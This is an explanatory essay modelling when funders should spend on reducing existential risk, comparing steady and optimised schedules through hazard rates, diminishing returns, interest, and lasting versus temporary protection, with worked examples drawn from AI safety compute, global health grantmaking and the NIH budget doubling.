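# Does the timing of spending on existential risk matter? Steady schedules compared with optimised ones

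## What is being compared: steady and optimised spending

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Governments, foundations and AI laboratories can pay for work that may lower it, such as pandemic detection or research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Their money is limited, so they have to decide how much to spend and when. The simplest plan is a steady schedule, which keeps spending constant. An optimised schedule varies the rate of spending to get the most safety from the same resources. The steady schedule does as well as the optimised one in some models and considerably worse in others.

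Suppose a funder has $1 billion, earns 5% a year on unspent money, and wants to reduce existential risk over the next 20 years. "Steady" could describe several quite different plans for spending this money, and the best plan depends on exactly what the funder wants to achieve.

### Hazard and survival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts four outcomes as existential catastrophes: humanity dies out early, lives on but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a dismal and irreparable form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. "Survival" here means avoiding all four.

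The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of getting through the period is e^(−H). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this arithmetic to the whole future of civilisation. Over the funder's 20 years, a hazard rate of 1% a year gives H = 0.2 and a survival chance of e^(−0.2), or 81.9%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 18.1% rather than 20%, because the later years add risk only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

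One per cent a year is a round number chosen for illustration. Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20% for the whole century as fairly typical, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 0.1 to 0.2% a year. Some scenarios for advanced AI are far more dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses one with a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months, a cumulative hazard H of about 1.39. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is no longer roughly proportional to H, so halving H lowers the probability from 75% to 50%, not to 37.5%.

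### What stays constant

The most literal steady schedule pays out the same dollar amount every year. If interest accrues continuously and the fund runs out after exactly 20 years, the payment is about $79 million a year. The payments total nearly $1.6 billion because the unspent part of the fund keeps earning interest.

Many foundations instead think of spending as a fraction of their capital. If a funder spends 10% of its capital each year and earns 5%, its capital shrinks by 5% a year, and its spending falls from $100 million to $37 million by year 20. If it spends 4%, its capital and spending both grow slowly. If it spends only the interest, it can spend $50 million a year indefinitely, which is steady both in dollars and as a fraction of capital.

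A government might prefer to spend a fixed share of national income. If the economy grows by 3% a year and the funder contributes the same share of GDP until the money runs out, annual spending rises from $61 million to $111 million.

| Schedule | Spending at the start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Left in the fund at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money each year | $79m | $79m | $79m | $0 |
| 10% of capital | $100m | $61m | $37m | $368m |
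| 4% of capital | $40m | $44m | $49m | $1,221m |
| Interest only | $50m | $50m | $50m | $1,000m |
| Fixed share of GDP (3% growth) | $61m | $82m | $111m | $0 |

The spending in each row is steady in some unit. The fixed share of GDP nearly doubles in dollars, and the equal payments of $79 million fall by about 45% as a share of GDP. Calling a plan "constant" without naming the unit therefore leaves it unclear whether spending rises or falls.

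The difference is greatest for AI laboratories, where spending is usually measured as a share of compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety research provides twice as much compute after six months and eight times as much after 18 months. If the $1 billion funder agreed to pay for such a share, and the price of compute stayed constant, a cost of $10 million in the first half-year would double every six months and use up the fund within three and a half years.

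This can affect how much a public pledge provides. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to superintelligence alignment (the work of making AI that is far more capable than people act as intended). The pledge did not cover compute acquired later. If OpenAI's compute then grew at the rate in Gan's scenario, it would be 256 times as large after four years, and the pledged amount would be less than 0.1% of the total.

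Whether a schedule is front-loaded, meaning that it spends more early in the period than a steady schedule would, also depends on the unit used to measure spending. If a laboratory cuts the share of its compute used for safety from 20% to 10% over a year in which its total compute quadruples, its safety spending is front-loaded as a share of compute, but the amount of compute it uses for safety doubles.

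### What the schedule is for

Suppose that without protection the hazard rate is 2% a year, and that a funder can afford either to halve it for all 20 years or to remove it completely for ten of them. Spreading protection evenly gives a hazard rate of 1% a year throughout. Early protection gives a rate of zero for the first decade and 2% a year for the second, and late protection gives the reverse. Cumulative hazard is 0.2 under all three plans, so each leaves an 81.9% chance of reaching year 20. A funder who cares only about survival to that date has no reason to prefer one plan over the others.

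A funder who counts the expected number of years survived has a reason to prefer early protection. Out of the 20 years, humanity can expect to live through 19.1 with early protection, 18.1 with even protection and 17.3 with late protection. A catastrophe is equally likely under all three plans, but it would tend to come later under early protection, when fewer of the 20 years are left to lose. A catastrophe in year 15 destroys five of those years, compared with 15 for one in year 5.

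The order changes again if the danger comes all at once. Suppose the whole risk lies in a single event in year 15, and protection lasts only while spending continues. Spending late then gives full protection against the event, spending evenly gives half as much, and spending early gives none. Much of the work on AI also judges a schedule by how well it prepares for a single event. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) look for the schedule that maximises the chance that things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They treat its arrival date as uncertain, whereas the example above uses a fixed date.

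Another goal is to survive indefinitely. This is close to Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if cumulative hazard stays finite over all future time. If the hazard rate returns to 2% after year 20 and stays there, that chance is zero whether protection comes early, evenly or late.

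So an optimised schedule is optimal only for a stated goal, and the same plan can be the best of the three for one funder and the worst for a funder with a different goal.

### Stating the gain

The timing gain is how much better the optimised schedule does than a specified steady schedule with the same starting resources. Authors report it as a relative improvement, as percentage points of risk, or as the extra money that would buy the same improvement under the steady schedule. The same result can look small or large depending on which measure they use.

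In Gan's model, a regulator limits how much service an AI laboratory's customers may lose to safety research, and this limit acts as the budget. At the main budget, the best constant safety share leaves a 57.68% chance of catastrophe. Letting the share change in twelve steps at the same budget lowers the chance to 51.01%.

That is a gain of 6.7 percentage points in the chance of survival, from 42.3% to 49.0%. In relative terms, the chance of survival rises by 16% and the risk falls by 12%. Gan reports that spending a constant share with three times the budget would bring the risk down to 40.91%, a much larger reduction than better timing achieves. The model's equations imply that a constant share would need roughly 60% more budget to match the better-timed schedule.

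The measures differ more when the risk is small. Cutting a 2% risk to 1.8% reduces the risk by 10%, but that is only 0.2 percentage points, and it raises the chance of survival by about 0.2%. Readers therefore need to know whether a percentage gain is relative to the risk or to the chance of survival. The money equivalent also depends on how much extra money achieves. If returns diminish steeply, even a slight improvement from timing is worth a large sum, because getting the same improvement by spending more would be expensive.

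Cook and Corlouer report that their optimised schedules generally improve the chance of success, in relative terms, by 5 to 15% over spending only the growth of the fund, and by 15 to 50% over spending a fixed 4% of capital a year. With their standard budget, the optimised schedule scores 0.317, which is approximately the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for other things that might go wrong first. If that is 15% better than the steady alternative, the alternative scores about 0.276, a difference of about four percentage points. In the same model, starting with 10% more money raises the score by 4.7%, and starting with 50% more raises it by 21.8%, so a 15% improvement is equivalent to starting with about a third more money. This conversion is approximate because the money figures apply to a funder who is already spending optimally.

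The gap between "5 to 15%" and "15 to 50%" comes entirely from the choice of steady schedule, and not all of it is due to timing. Cook and Corlouer assume that the fund at first grows by 20% a year. A funder who spends 4% of it each year leaves most of that growth unspent, so a good part of the larger gain probably comes from spending more overall. The interest-only plan has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the 20-year example, it leaves the original $1 billion unspent, which is sensible if the danger continues but wasteful if nothing after year 20 matters. A steady schedule that spends the whole fund by the end of the period, like the $79 million a year, is a stricter test of what timing alone can add.

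### How much to spend and when to spend it

The question of when to spend assumes that the total has already been decided. The economist Charles Jones (2025) considers how large that total should be in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, using the value that governments place on a life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

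In Jones's model, a single danger either strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of years, during which people give up part of their income to reduce the risk. They should increase this spending until the loss from giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the value of the resulting fall in risk, given the value of the life they have left. In the baseline case, the period is ten years and the risk without any spending is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the reducible part. The best response is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only the interests of people now alive.

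Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of the draws. In 33.1%, the right amount was zero, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Fewer than 2% of the draws fell in between. "At least 1% in most cases" is therefore accurate, but the result is close to all or nothing. The two-thirds majority depends as much on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs as on anything known about AI.

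The best share of GDP to spend each year falls from 16.9% when the danger is five years away to 10.2% when it is twenty years away. Total spending still rises, from about 0.85 of a year's GDP to about two years' worth, because the cost is spread over more time. But Jones assumes that spending is even over the years before the danger. The risk at the end depends only on the total, so a dollar in the first year reduces it as much as a dollar in the last, and the model cannot show whether another pattern would be better.

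*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a future with risky transformative AI to one in which the benefits are certain but society follows a steady schedule, giving up a fixed fraction of its consumption every year for ever. Even at a risk near the bottom of AI experts' range, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10%. That fraction is the most that complete safety would be worth giving up. It does not establish that a spending programme of any size could make AI completely safe.

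Work on when to spend is about a decade old. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists a 2014 essay by Toby Ord and a 2015 technical report by Owen Cotton-Barratt. It also compares the cases for working on near-term and later risks. Only people today can act on near-term risks, which they also understand better than distant ones, while later generations can deal with later risks themselves. But the later risks may be larger, and capacity built now could increase the total effort against them. These considerations apply to a fund of any size, including one far smaller than Jones would recommend.

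## When timing is irrelevant, and how much it can gain

In the example with a 2% hazard rate, early, even and late protection gave the same chance of reaching year 20. That tie rests on five assumptions:

1. The funder wants humanity to survive until a fixed date, T years away, and does not mind when before that date a catastrophe would come.
2. Unspent money earns no interest and prices stay the same, so the budget B is worth the same at every date.
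3. Spending has only a flow effect, meaning that it protects while the money is going out and not afterwards.
4. A dollar is equally effective at every date.
5. Returns are proportional, so twice the spending in a year takes twice as much off that year's hazard rate.

Let h be the hazard rate without any spending, x(t) the rate of spending at date t, and a the amount by which each dollar lowers the hazard rate. The hazard rate at date t is then h − a·x(t). Adding this up over T years gives hT minus a times everything the funder spends, and the funder spends B in total:

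cumulative hazard = hT − aB

The schedule x(t) no longer appears in the expression. In the example, hT is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. If a budget of $1 billion, spent at $50 million a year for 20 years, halves the hazard rate, then aB is 0.2. Cumulative hazard is therefore 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for any schedule, which again gives an 81.9% chance of survival.

The irrelevance result applies only to schedules that never exceed $100 million a year. Spending that amount reduces the hazard rate to zero, so anything more in the same year is wasted. A funder who spent the whole $1 billion in the first year would waste $900 million and face 19 unprotected years, with a 68% chance of survival.

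Timing can be irrelevant even when the danger changes over time. Suppose the baseline hazard rate is 3% for ten years and 1% for the next ten. The total is still 0.4, and each dollar still removes the same amount whenever it is spent, so timing makes no difference. A dangerous decade is a reason to spend more in that decade only if money removes more risk then, which is often plausible. For example, a programme that prevents a third of pandemics prevents more of them when pandemics are common. Timing matters in that case because a dollar is no longer equally effective at every date.

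### Diminishing returns make the steady schedule best

Proportional returns are the least believable of the five assumptions. The first million dollars in a year usually goes to the best people and projects, and the next million to slightly worse ones. Suppose instead that spending at rate x lowers the hazard rate by g(x), where g rises more slowly as x grows. A common choice is g(x) = a·x^η, where η is called the returns exponent. At η = 1 returns are proportional, and at η = 0.5 a funder must spend four times as much to double the reduction in the hazard rate.

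With the other four assumptions unchanged, the steady schedule is now strictly better than every other. To prove it, let m = B/T be the steady rate, and draw the tangent to the curve g at m. Because the curve bends downwards, it lies below this line everywhere except at m:

g(x) ≤ g(m) + g′(m)·(x − m)

This holds at every date, so it also holds when summed over the T years. The last term then becomes g′(m)·(B − mT), which is zero because mT = B. Total protection is therefore at most T·g(m), which steady spending achieves. A schedule that departs from m for any length of time gives less protection. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, the general rule that the average value of a curve of this shape over varying inputs is lower than its value at the average input.

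Uneven spending can lower the chance of survival considerably. Suppose η = 0.5 and $50 million a year again halves the 2% hazard rate. Spending $100 million a year for ten years and nothing for the other ten then lowers the hazard rate by 1.41 percentage points in the funded years, compared with two points under proportional returns. Cumulative hazard is 0.259 and the chance of survival is 77.2%, against 81.9% for the steady schedule. If η were above 1, the inequality would reverse and concentrated spending would do better.

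Diminishing returns alone are never a reason to vary the rate of spending. An optimised schedule can beat a steady one only if something else changes over time.

### What happens when conditions change

Two things can change in the simplest version. The effectiveness of spending at date t is w(t), and the present price of a dollar spent at date t is p(t). With 5% interest, a funder needs to set aside only 61 cents today to spend a dollar in ten years, and 37 cents to spend one in 20 years. The funder then has to choose x(t) to maximise

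∫ w(t)·x(t)^η dt, subject to ∫ p(t)·x(t) dt = B.

Consider moving one present dollar to date t. It becomes 1/p(t) dollars by then, and each of these adds η·w(t)·x(t)^(η−1) to the total. If the result were higher at one date than at another, the funder could do better by shifting money towards it. At the optimum it must therefore equal the same constant at all dates, and solving for x gives

x(t) ∝ (w(t)/p(t))^(1/(1−η)).

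The ratio w/p is the value for money of spending at date t. With η = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a date that offers twice the value for money of another should get four times the spending. With η = 0.3 it should get 2.7 times as much, and with η = 0.9 about a thousand times as much.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, uses the same rule. In 2021 it explained that it holds grants in different programmes and years to a single standard of cost-effectiveness, after adjusting for investment returns, because if the standards differed, moving money towards the higher one would do more good. It expected the standard to fall by roughly 4% a year in nominal terms, largely because of those returns.

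Only the ratio w/p matters, so changes in effectiveness and price can cancel out. If money earns 5% a year while opportunities get worse at 5% a year, w/p stays constant and the steady schedule is best again. Open Philanthropy saw something similar in global health. Its money was growing, but the world was getting better, which left fewer cheap ways to improve it. In its model, the best plan was to spend about 9% of assets a year, with dollar amounts declining over time, though it suspected the decline might be a flaw in the model.

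How much does the best schedule gain over paying out the same dollar amount every year? Putting the formula for x back into the two integrals gives an exact ratio. Write W for the average of w over the period, P for the average of p, and M for the average of w^(1/(1−η))·p^(−η/(1−η)). Then

best output ÷ steady output = M^(1−η)·P^η ÷ W.

The budget has cancelled, so the percentage gain is the same for a large fund as for a small one.

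There is also a useful approximation for small variations. If the logarithm of a quantity varies only a little, the log of its average is close to the average of its log plus half the variance of its log. Apply this to M, P and W, and the averages cancel. What remains is

Var(log w − η·log p)/(2(1−η)) + (η/2)·Var(log p) − ½·Var(log w),

which simplifies to

timing gain ≈ η/(2(1−η)) × the variance over time of log(w/p).

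The gain from optimising the timing of spending depends on how much value for money varies over time and how slowly returns diminish. The gain grows with the square of the variation, so it is very small when value for money varies modestly but can be large when it varies a lot.

### Putting numbers on the gain

The figures below are original calculations from these formulas, not published estimates. The first case considers interest alone, with constant effectiveness (w = 1) and money earning 5% a year for 20 years. Then log(w/p) is 0.05t, which rises evenly from 0 to 1, so its variance is 1/12. For η = 0.5, the approximation gives a gain of ½ × 1/12, or 4.2%. The exact formula gives the same result. M is the average of e^(0.05t), which is 1.718, P is 0.632 and W is 1, and the square root of 1.718 × 0.632 is 1.042.

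The next table makes the same comparison for other exponents and a fund of $1 billion, with steady payments of $79 million a year as the alternative. The last column shows how much larger the fund would have to be for steady payments to do as well.

| Returns exponent η | Best spending rate at the start | Best spending rate at year 20 | Timing gain | Equivalent extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
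| 0.3 | $40m a year | $167m a year | 1.8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | $29m a year | $215m a year | 4.2% | 9% |
| 0.9 | $0.06m a year | $1,223m a year | 31% | 35% |
| 1 | nothing | everything at the last moment | 72% | 72% |

At η = 0.5, the best schedule shifts spending so that it rises more than sevenfold over the period, but this reduces cumulative hazard by an amount only 4.2% larger than steady payments would. The effect on survival is smaller still. If steady payments halve a 2% hazard rate, they reduce cumulative hazard by 0.2. Making that reduction 4.2% larger raises the chance of survival from 81.9% to 82.6%.

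At the bottom of the table, where returns are proportional to spending, the best schedule is to let the whole fund grow to $2.7 billion and spend it at the end, which gives 72% more than equal payments. The real gain would be lower, because the hazard rate cannot fall below zero and this limits what such a burst of spending could achieve. The 31% gain at η = 0.9 already depends on spending 92% of all the money in the last five years.

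If there is no interest and effectiveness changes tenfold over the period at a constant percentage rate, the exact gain is about 8% for η = 0.3 and 19% for η = 0.5. The approximation is less accurate here, giving 9.5% and 22%. The gain is the same whether effectiveness rises or falls, because the same schedule run backwards does equally well. A twofold change would give a gain of only 1 to 2%, and a hundredfold change would give 24% for η = 0.3 and 53% for η = 0.5.

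With the 5% interest restored and η still at 0.5, the gain from optimising the schedule depends heavily on whether effectiveness rises or falls over time. If it rises tenfold, interest and effectiveness both favour waiting, and the optimised schedule gains 41% over equal payments. If it falls tenfold, interest offsets part of the fall, and the gain is only about 6%. So even if early work is ten times as effective as late work, a funder may gain little from front-loading.

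### Why being slightly wrong costs little

Under the best schedule, the last dollar does the same amount of good at every date, so moving one dollar from one year to another makes almost no difference. Moving more money opens a gap between the good the last dollar does in each year, because the added money funds worse opportunities and the cuts remove better ones. The loss is roughly the amount moved times half this gap. Doubling the amount moved also doubles the gap, so the loss roughly quadruples.

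When steady spending is best and η is 0.5, a funder who spends 20% too much half the time and 20% too little the rest loses 0.5% of the protection that steady spending would give. If the errors are 50%, the loss is 3.4%. A funder who spends the whole budget in half of the years and nothing in the others loses 29%.

Open Philanthropy found this flatness when deciding how much to give to GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends charities. *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Karnofsky 2020) describes a simulation that used estimates of investment returns, other donors' plans and how fast opportunities get worse as spending rises within a year. In the simulation, a range of spending levels were nearly equally good. Open Philanthropy therefore followed its main funders' preference for spending sooner and chose $100 million, the top of the range.

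Two years later the range was wider. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, put the right amount for the year at roughly $250 million to $450 million, depending on assumptions, and settled on $350 million. Open Philanthropy (2022) estimated in a note to the same post that, even without those uncertainties, giving $100 million too much or too little would do only as much harm as wasting about $5 million.

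We can check that estimate using Open Philanthropy's assumption that the value of the last dollar falls by 23% when funding doubles. On that curve, raising funding from $350 million to $450 million lowers that value by 9%. Half of 9%, times $100 million, is $4.5 million.

Small departures from the best schedule lose little protection, but large ones can lose a lot. Suppose a funder with η = 0.5 expects effectiveness to rise tenfold and plans accordingly, but it falls tenfold instead. The funder ends up with 45% less protection than equal payments would have given, instead of the 19% gain it expected.

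Despite this flatness, the gain at η = 0.9 is 31%. Returns are then nearly proportional to spending, so an error of a given size reduces the benefit even less than it does at η = 0.5. But the best schedule concentrates spending so heavily on the best dates that equal payments are very far from it.

### What is known about the returns exponent

Nobody has measured η for existential risk reduction. The nearest evidence comes from global health and from research in general. Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's opportunities with "eta=.375", but its eta is how fast the value of the last dollar falls as spending rises. The returns exponent η used here is one minus that, or 0.625. With that exponent and 5% interest, optimising the timing of spending over 20 years would gain 7%.

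Open Philanthropy expected returns to diminish more steeply for research and advocacy than for distributing health supplies. In Berger and Favaloro's illustration, the first $10 million given to a bednet charity might achieve 1,100 units of good per dollar and the next $10 million might achieve 1,000, because the charity can move on to an area with slightly less malaria. For a charity that researches malaria treatments, the figure might fall from 2,000 to 500, since there may not be enough specialists to hire. These invented figures imply returns exponents of about 0.93 for bednets and 0.32 for research.

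*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates of how much new knowledge extra research resources produce. The average exponent was around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured resources by labour and lower when they covered only rich countries. An exponent of 0.2 would cut the gain in the interest-only case to 1%, and the gain from a tenfold change in effectiveness to about 5%. But these estimates are for the research effort as a whole. A small funder's returns may diminish less in a large field, because its money barely changes the total.

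Modellers mostly choose a value and then test others. Gan uses an exponent of 1/2 to illustrate the pace of AI capability research, and Cook and Corlouer give their own estimates for AI safety work.

The EA Forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a reason why a power law might be roughly right. Suppose a funder takes the best opportunities first, and the amount of money that opportunities above cost-effectiveness q can absorb is proportional to q^(−α), a power-law or Pareto distribution. The cost-effectiveness of the last dollar is then proportional to total spending raised to the power −1/α, so the returns exponent η is 1 − 1/α. If halving the minimum cost-effectiveness allows four times as much spending, α is 2 and η is 0.5. If it allows only twice as much, α is 1 and returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. A commenter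 on the post thought the Pareto assumption reasonable where there are very many slightly useful ways to spend money, but was drawn to a different distribution for the difficulty of research breakthroughs.

A power law is least reliable at very low spending. It makes the first dollar at any date infinitely valuable, so the formula for x(t) never sets spending to exactly zero, however poor the date. The power law therefore can't be used to determine whether it is ever right to stop spending altogether.

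### Diminishing within a year or over the whole total

The proof that steady spending is optimal assumes that returns diminish within each year and reset in the next. That fits limits that renew, such as the number of good applicants in a hiring round, but not a field's stock of tractable problems. Once researchers have solved the easy ones, only harder ones are left for later years.

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns in many fields are roughly logarithmic for this second reason. Suppose a field contains many problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. The field then has about as many problems that cost $1 million to $2 million as problems that cost $2 million to $4 million. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve about the same number of problems each time total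 resources double.

The logarithmic rule holds up fairly well if researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem in parallel. In a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the value of extra work fell to about a quarter as total resources rose from 200 to 1,000 units. With logarithmic returns it would have fallen to a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2, because the problems were running out. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, and it also fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

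*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) similarly assumes that, for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources put into it before the deadline. The value of an extra unit of work is therefore proportional to one over that total.

If returns diminish only with total spending, Jensen's inequality no longer favours a steady schedule. Without interest, a dollar adds the same amount to the total in year 1 as in year 19, so timing is again irrelevant, as it was in Jones's model. With 5% interest, the funder should wait until the last moment and spend $2.7 billion, compared with $1.6 billion in equal payments. Under logarithmic returns, the extra money does nearly four-fifths as much good as doubling the total. This assumes that early work keeps its value until the deadline, which is true of some knowledge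 but not of protection that lasts only while it is funded.

Returns can diminish both within each year and over the total. Suppose each year's spending produces knowledge in proportion to its square root, the knowledge adds up, and the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the sum. The schedule that produces the most knowledge also gives the best chance of success, so the returns within a year determine which schedule is best. The returns over the total affect only how much the improvement is worth. In the interest-only case, the best schedule still yields 4.2% more knowledge, but this raises the chance of success only about 6% as much as doubling the knowledge would.

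It therefore matters whether good opportunities come back after a year of heavy spending. In global health they did, at least for a time. Open Philanthropy tripled its grants to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021. Berger and Favaloro had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million of opportunities above a given standard in 2022, but it was on track to find at least $600 million. This may be partly because GiveWell was searching harder, which itself takes money and time.

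### Start-up costs and the cost of changing pace

A programme may also have costs that do not depend on how much it does, such as offices, equipment and management. These work against a steady schedule, because a programme that runs only half the time pays them half as often. Let the average budget be m a year, the fixed cost F for each year of operation, and s the share of the time that the programme runs. Only money above the fixed cost gives protection, so total protection is proportional to

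s^(1−η)·(m − F·s)^η.

The best share of time to run the programme, s, is (1−η)·m/F, or all the time if that number is 1 or more. Running it on and off is therefore better only when fixed costs, F, exceed a share 1 − η of the average budget, m. With a budget of $50 million a year, that threshold is $25 million if η = 0.5 and $5 million if η = 0.9. The calculation assumes that the programme can close and reopen for free, and the cost of losing and rehiring staff would favour continuous operation.

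Changing the pace of spending can create a separate problem, as it did when the US government doubled the budget of its main funder of biomedical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied what followed in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The budget abruptly stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost 10.9% of its value after adjusting for rising research costs. Laboratories had hired many more postdoctoral researchers during the boom, but the number of scientists leading projects had barely changed. When the money levelled off, the new researchers competed for too few positions. Among previously funded scientists, the success rate of grant applications fell from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006.

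In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the cost of expansion rises more than proportionately with its speed. Opening five laboratories at once, for example, is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If so, gradual expansion is the cheapest way to build a larger research effort. They found little sign that the doubling had sped up scientific output, though they could not know what would have happened without it. They also allow that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth.

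Costs of this kind reduce the gain from timing because an optimised schedule incurs them whenever it changes pace. Adjusted for inflation in research costs, the NIH budget grew by about 11% a year during the doubling. Spending under the best schedule at η = 0.5 with 5% interest grows by 10% a year, for 20 years rather than five. A $29 million programme may manage that growth more easily than a national research system, but the costs would use up some of the 4.2% gain.

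The steady schedule has its own difficulty at the start, because a new funder must go from spending nothing to paying out $79 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy said that quadrupling its own spending within a year would probably require a much lower standard for grants, while quadrupling over a decade would leave more time to build a strategy and probably would not lower the standard as much. Some organisations do grow quickly. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It did so after years of building up a research staff, which it was still expanding to direct more money later.

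## Protection that lasts: why the kind of work decides when to do it

The proof that steady spending is optimal assumes that the spending has a flow effect, meaning that it reduces risk only while it continues. Other work has a stock effect, because it produces something, such as knowledge or trained people, that keeps reducing risk after the spending ends.

Laboratory containment is a flow effect, because a site that handles dangerous viruses is safe today only if its staff follow the procedures today. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, and in 2014 GlaxoSmithKline accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated polio virus into a Belgian river, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Any care these sites had taken in earlier years did not prevent the releases. Outbreak monitoring is similar,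 since it detects a new disease only while people are collecting and testing samples.

Research has a stock effect, because a result needs almost no upkeep once found. Institutions and fields of study have one too. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not yet understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

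Many programmes provide both temporary and lasting protection. A disease-monitoring network pays for this month's tests, but also for laboratories and trained staff that would still be useful after a gap in funding. A funder therefore has to classify a programme by how much protection would remain some years after the money stopped, not by its subject.

### The same effort over two decades

Suppose each of two decades carries a hazard of 0.1 × e^(−S), where S is the protection in force during that decade. With no protection, the cumulative hazard is 0.2. A funder has two units of effort, and each adds 1 to S from the start of the decade in which the funder uses it.

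| Plan | Cumulative hazard if protection is a flow | Cumulative hazard if protection is a stock |
|---|---|---|
| Both units in the first decade | 0.114 | 0.027 |
| One unit in each decade | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Both units in the second decade | 0.114 | 0.114 |

With flow effects, spending one unit in each of the two decades lowers each decade's hazard from 0.1 to 0.037, for a total of 0.074. Spending both units in one decade lowers its hazard to 0.014 but leaves the other at 0.1, for a total of 0.114. The even split leaves less total hazard, as Jensen's inequality implies, because the first unit in a decade removes 0.063 of hazard and the second only 0.023.

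With stock effects, protection from the first decade lasts into the second. Using both units in the first decade gives S = 2 throughout, so the hazard is 0.014 in each decade. The even split gives S = 1 and then S = 2, so the hazards are 0.037 and 0.014. The second decade is equally safe under both plans, but the even split leaves the first less protected. The chance of catastrophe is 4.9% with the even split and 2.7% when both units are used in the first decade.

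This assumes that two units of work produce as much when done together as when done separately. If they produce less together, the early plan loses some of its advantage, but it still beats the even split as long as together they produce at least 1.38 units of protection. When output grows with the square root of spending, doubling the first decade's budget produces 1.41 units, so the early plan is only slightly better. The best plan in that case spends about seven-eighths of the money in the first decade and reduces cumulative hazard to 0.043.

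### What a unit of lasting protection is worth

A small addition to a lasting stock reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. Its value is therefore proportional to the hazard still ahead. Gan derives this for safety knowledge in an AI laboratory and writes the value at date t as

A(t) = ∫ λ(v) dv, from t to T,

where λ(v) is the hazard rate at date v and T is the date when the danger ends. A unit of flow protection is worth only the hazard at the moment when someone pays for it.

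As danger passes, A(t) falls. If the hazard rate is constant for 20 years, a unit of research completed in year 10 is worth half as much as one completed at the start, and a unit completed in year 18 is worth a tenth as much. The rate of decline rises from 5% a year at the start to 10% by year 10 and 50% by year 18. A funder who earns 5% interest on unspent money breaks even on waiting at the start and loses by waiting after that.

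The principle favours early work only to the extent that danger comes early. If the whole risk lies in a single event in year 15, the remaining hazard is the same at every earlier date. A finding in year 14 then protects as well as one in year 1, if people have time to use it, and the funder has a reason to wait because unspent money earns interest. Most real cases probably lie between these two extremes. Gan puts three-quarters of the hazard in the second half of AI's development and still finds that safety research should come early relative to the computing power that customers receive.

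### When protection wears out

Lasting protection rarely lasts for ever. Researchers change jobs, agencies lose their budgets, and a technique for controlling one kind of AI system may not work on its successor. In the two-decade example, let k be the share of the first decade's protection that survives into the second. If the funder uses x units first and 2 − x later, cumulative hazard is

0.1 × e^(−x) + 0.1 × e^(−(kx + 2 − x)).

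The best x is (2 − ln(1 − k))/(2 − k), or 2 if the formula gives more than the funder has. The table converts k into an annual rate of loss.

| Loss per year | Share surviving to the second decade | Hazard, both units first | Hazard, even split | Best share of effort in the first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.027 | 0.050 | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.044 | 0.057 | 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 74% |
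| 20% | 11% | 0.094 | 0.070 | 56% |
| Everything | 0% | 0.114 | 0.074 | 50% |

If protection fades by about 10% a year, spending the whole budget first does no better than splitting it evenly. Some preference for early work remains unless protection is lost completely, because work in the first decade protects that decade fully and the next one partly. By 20% a year, the preference is slight.

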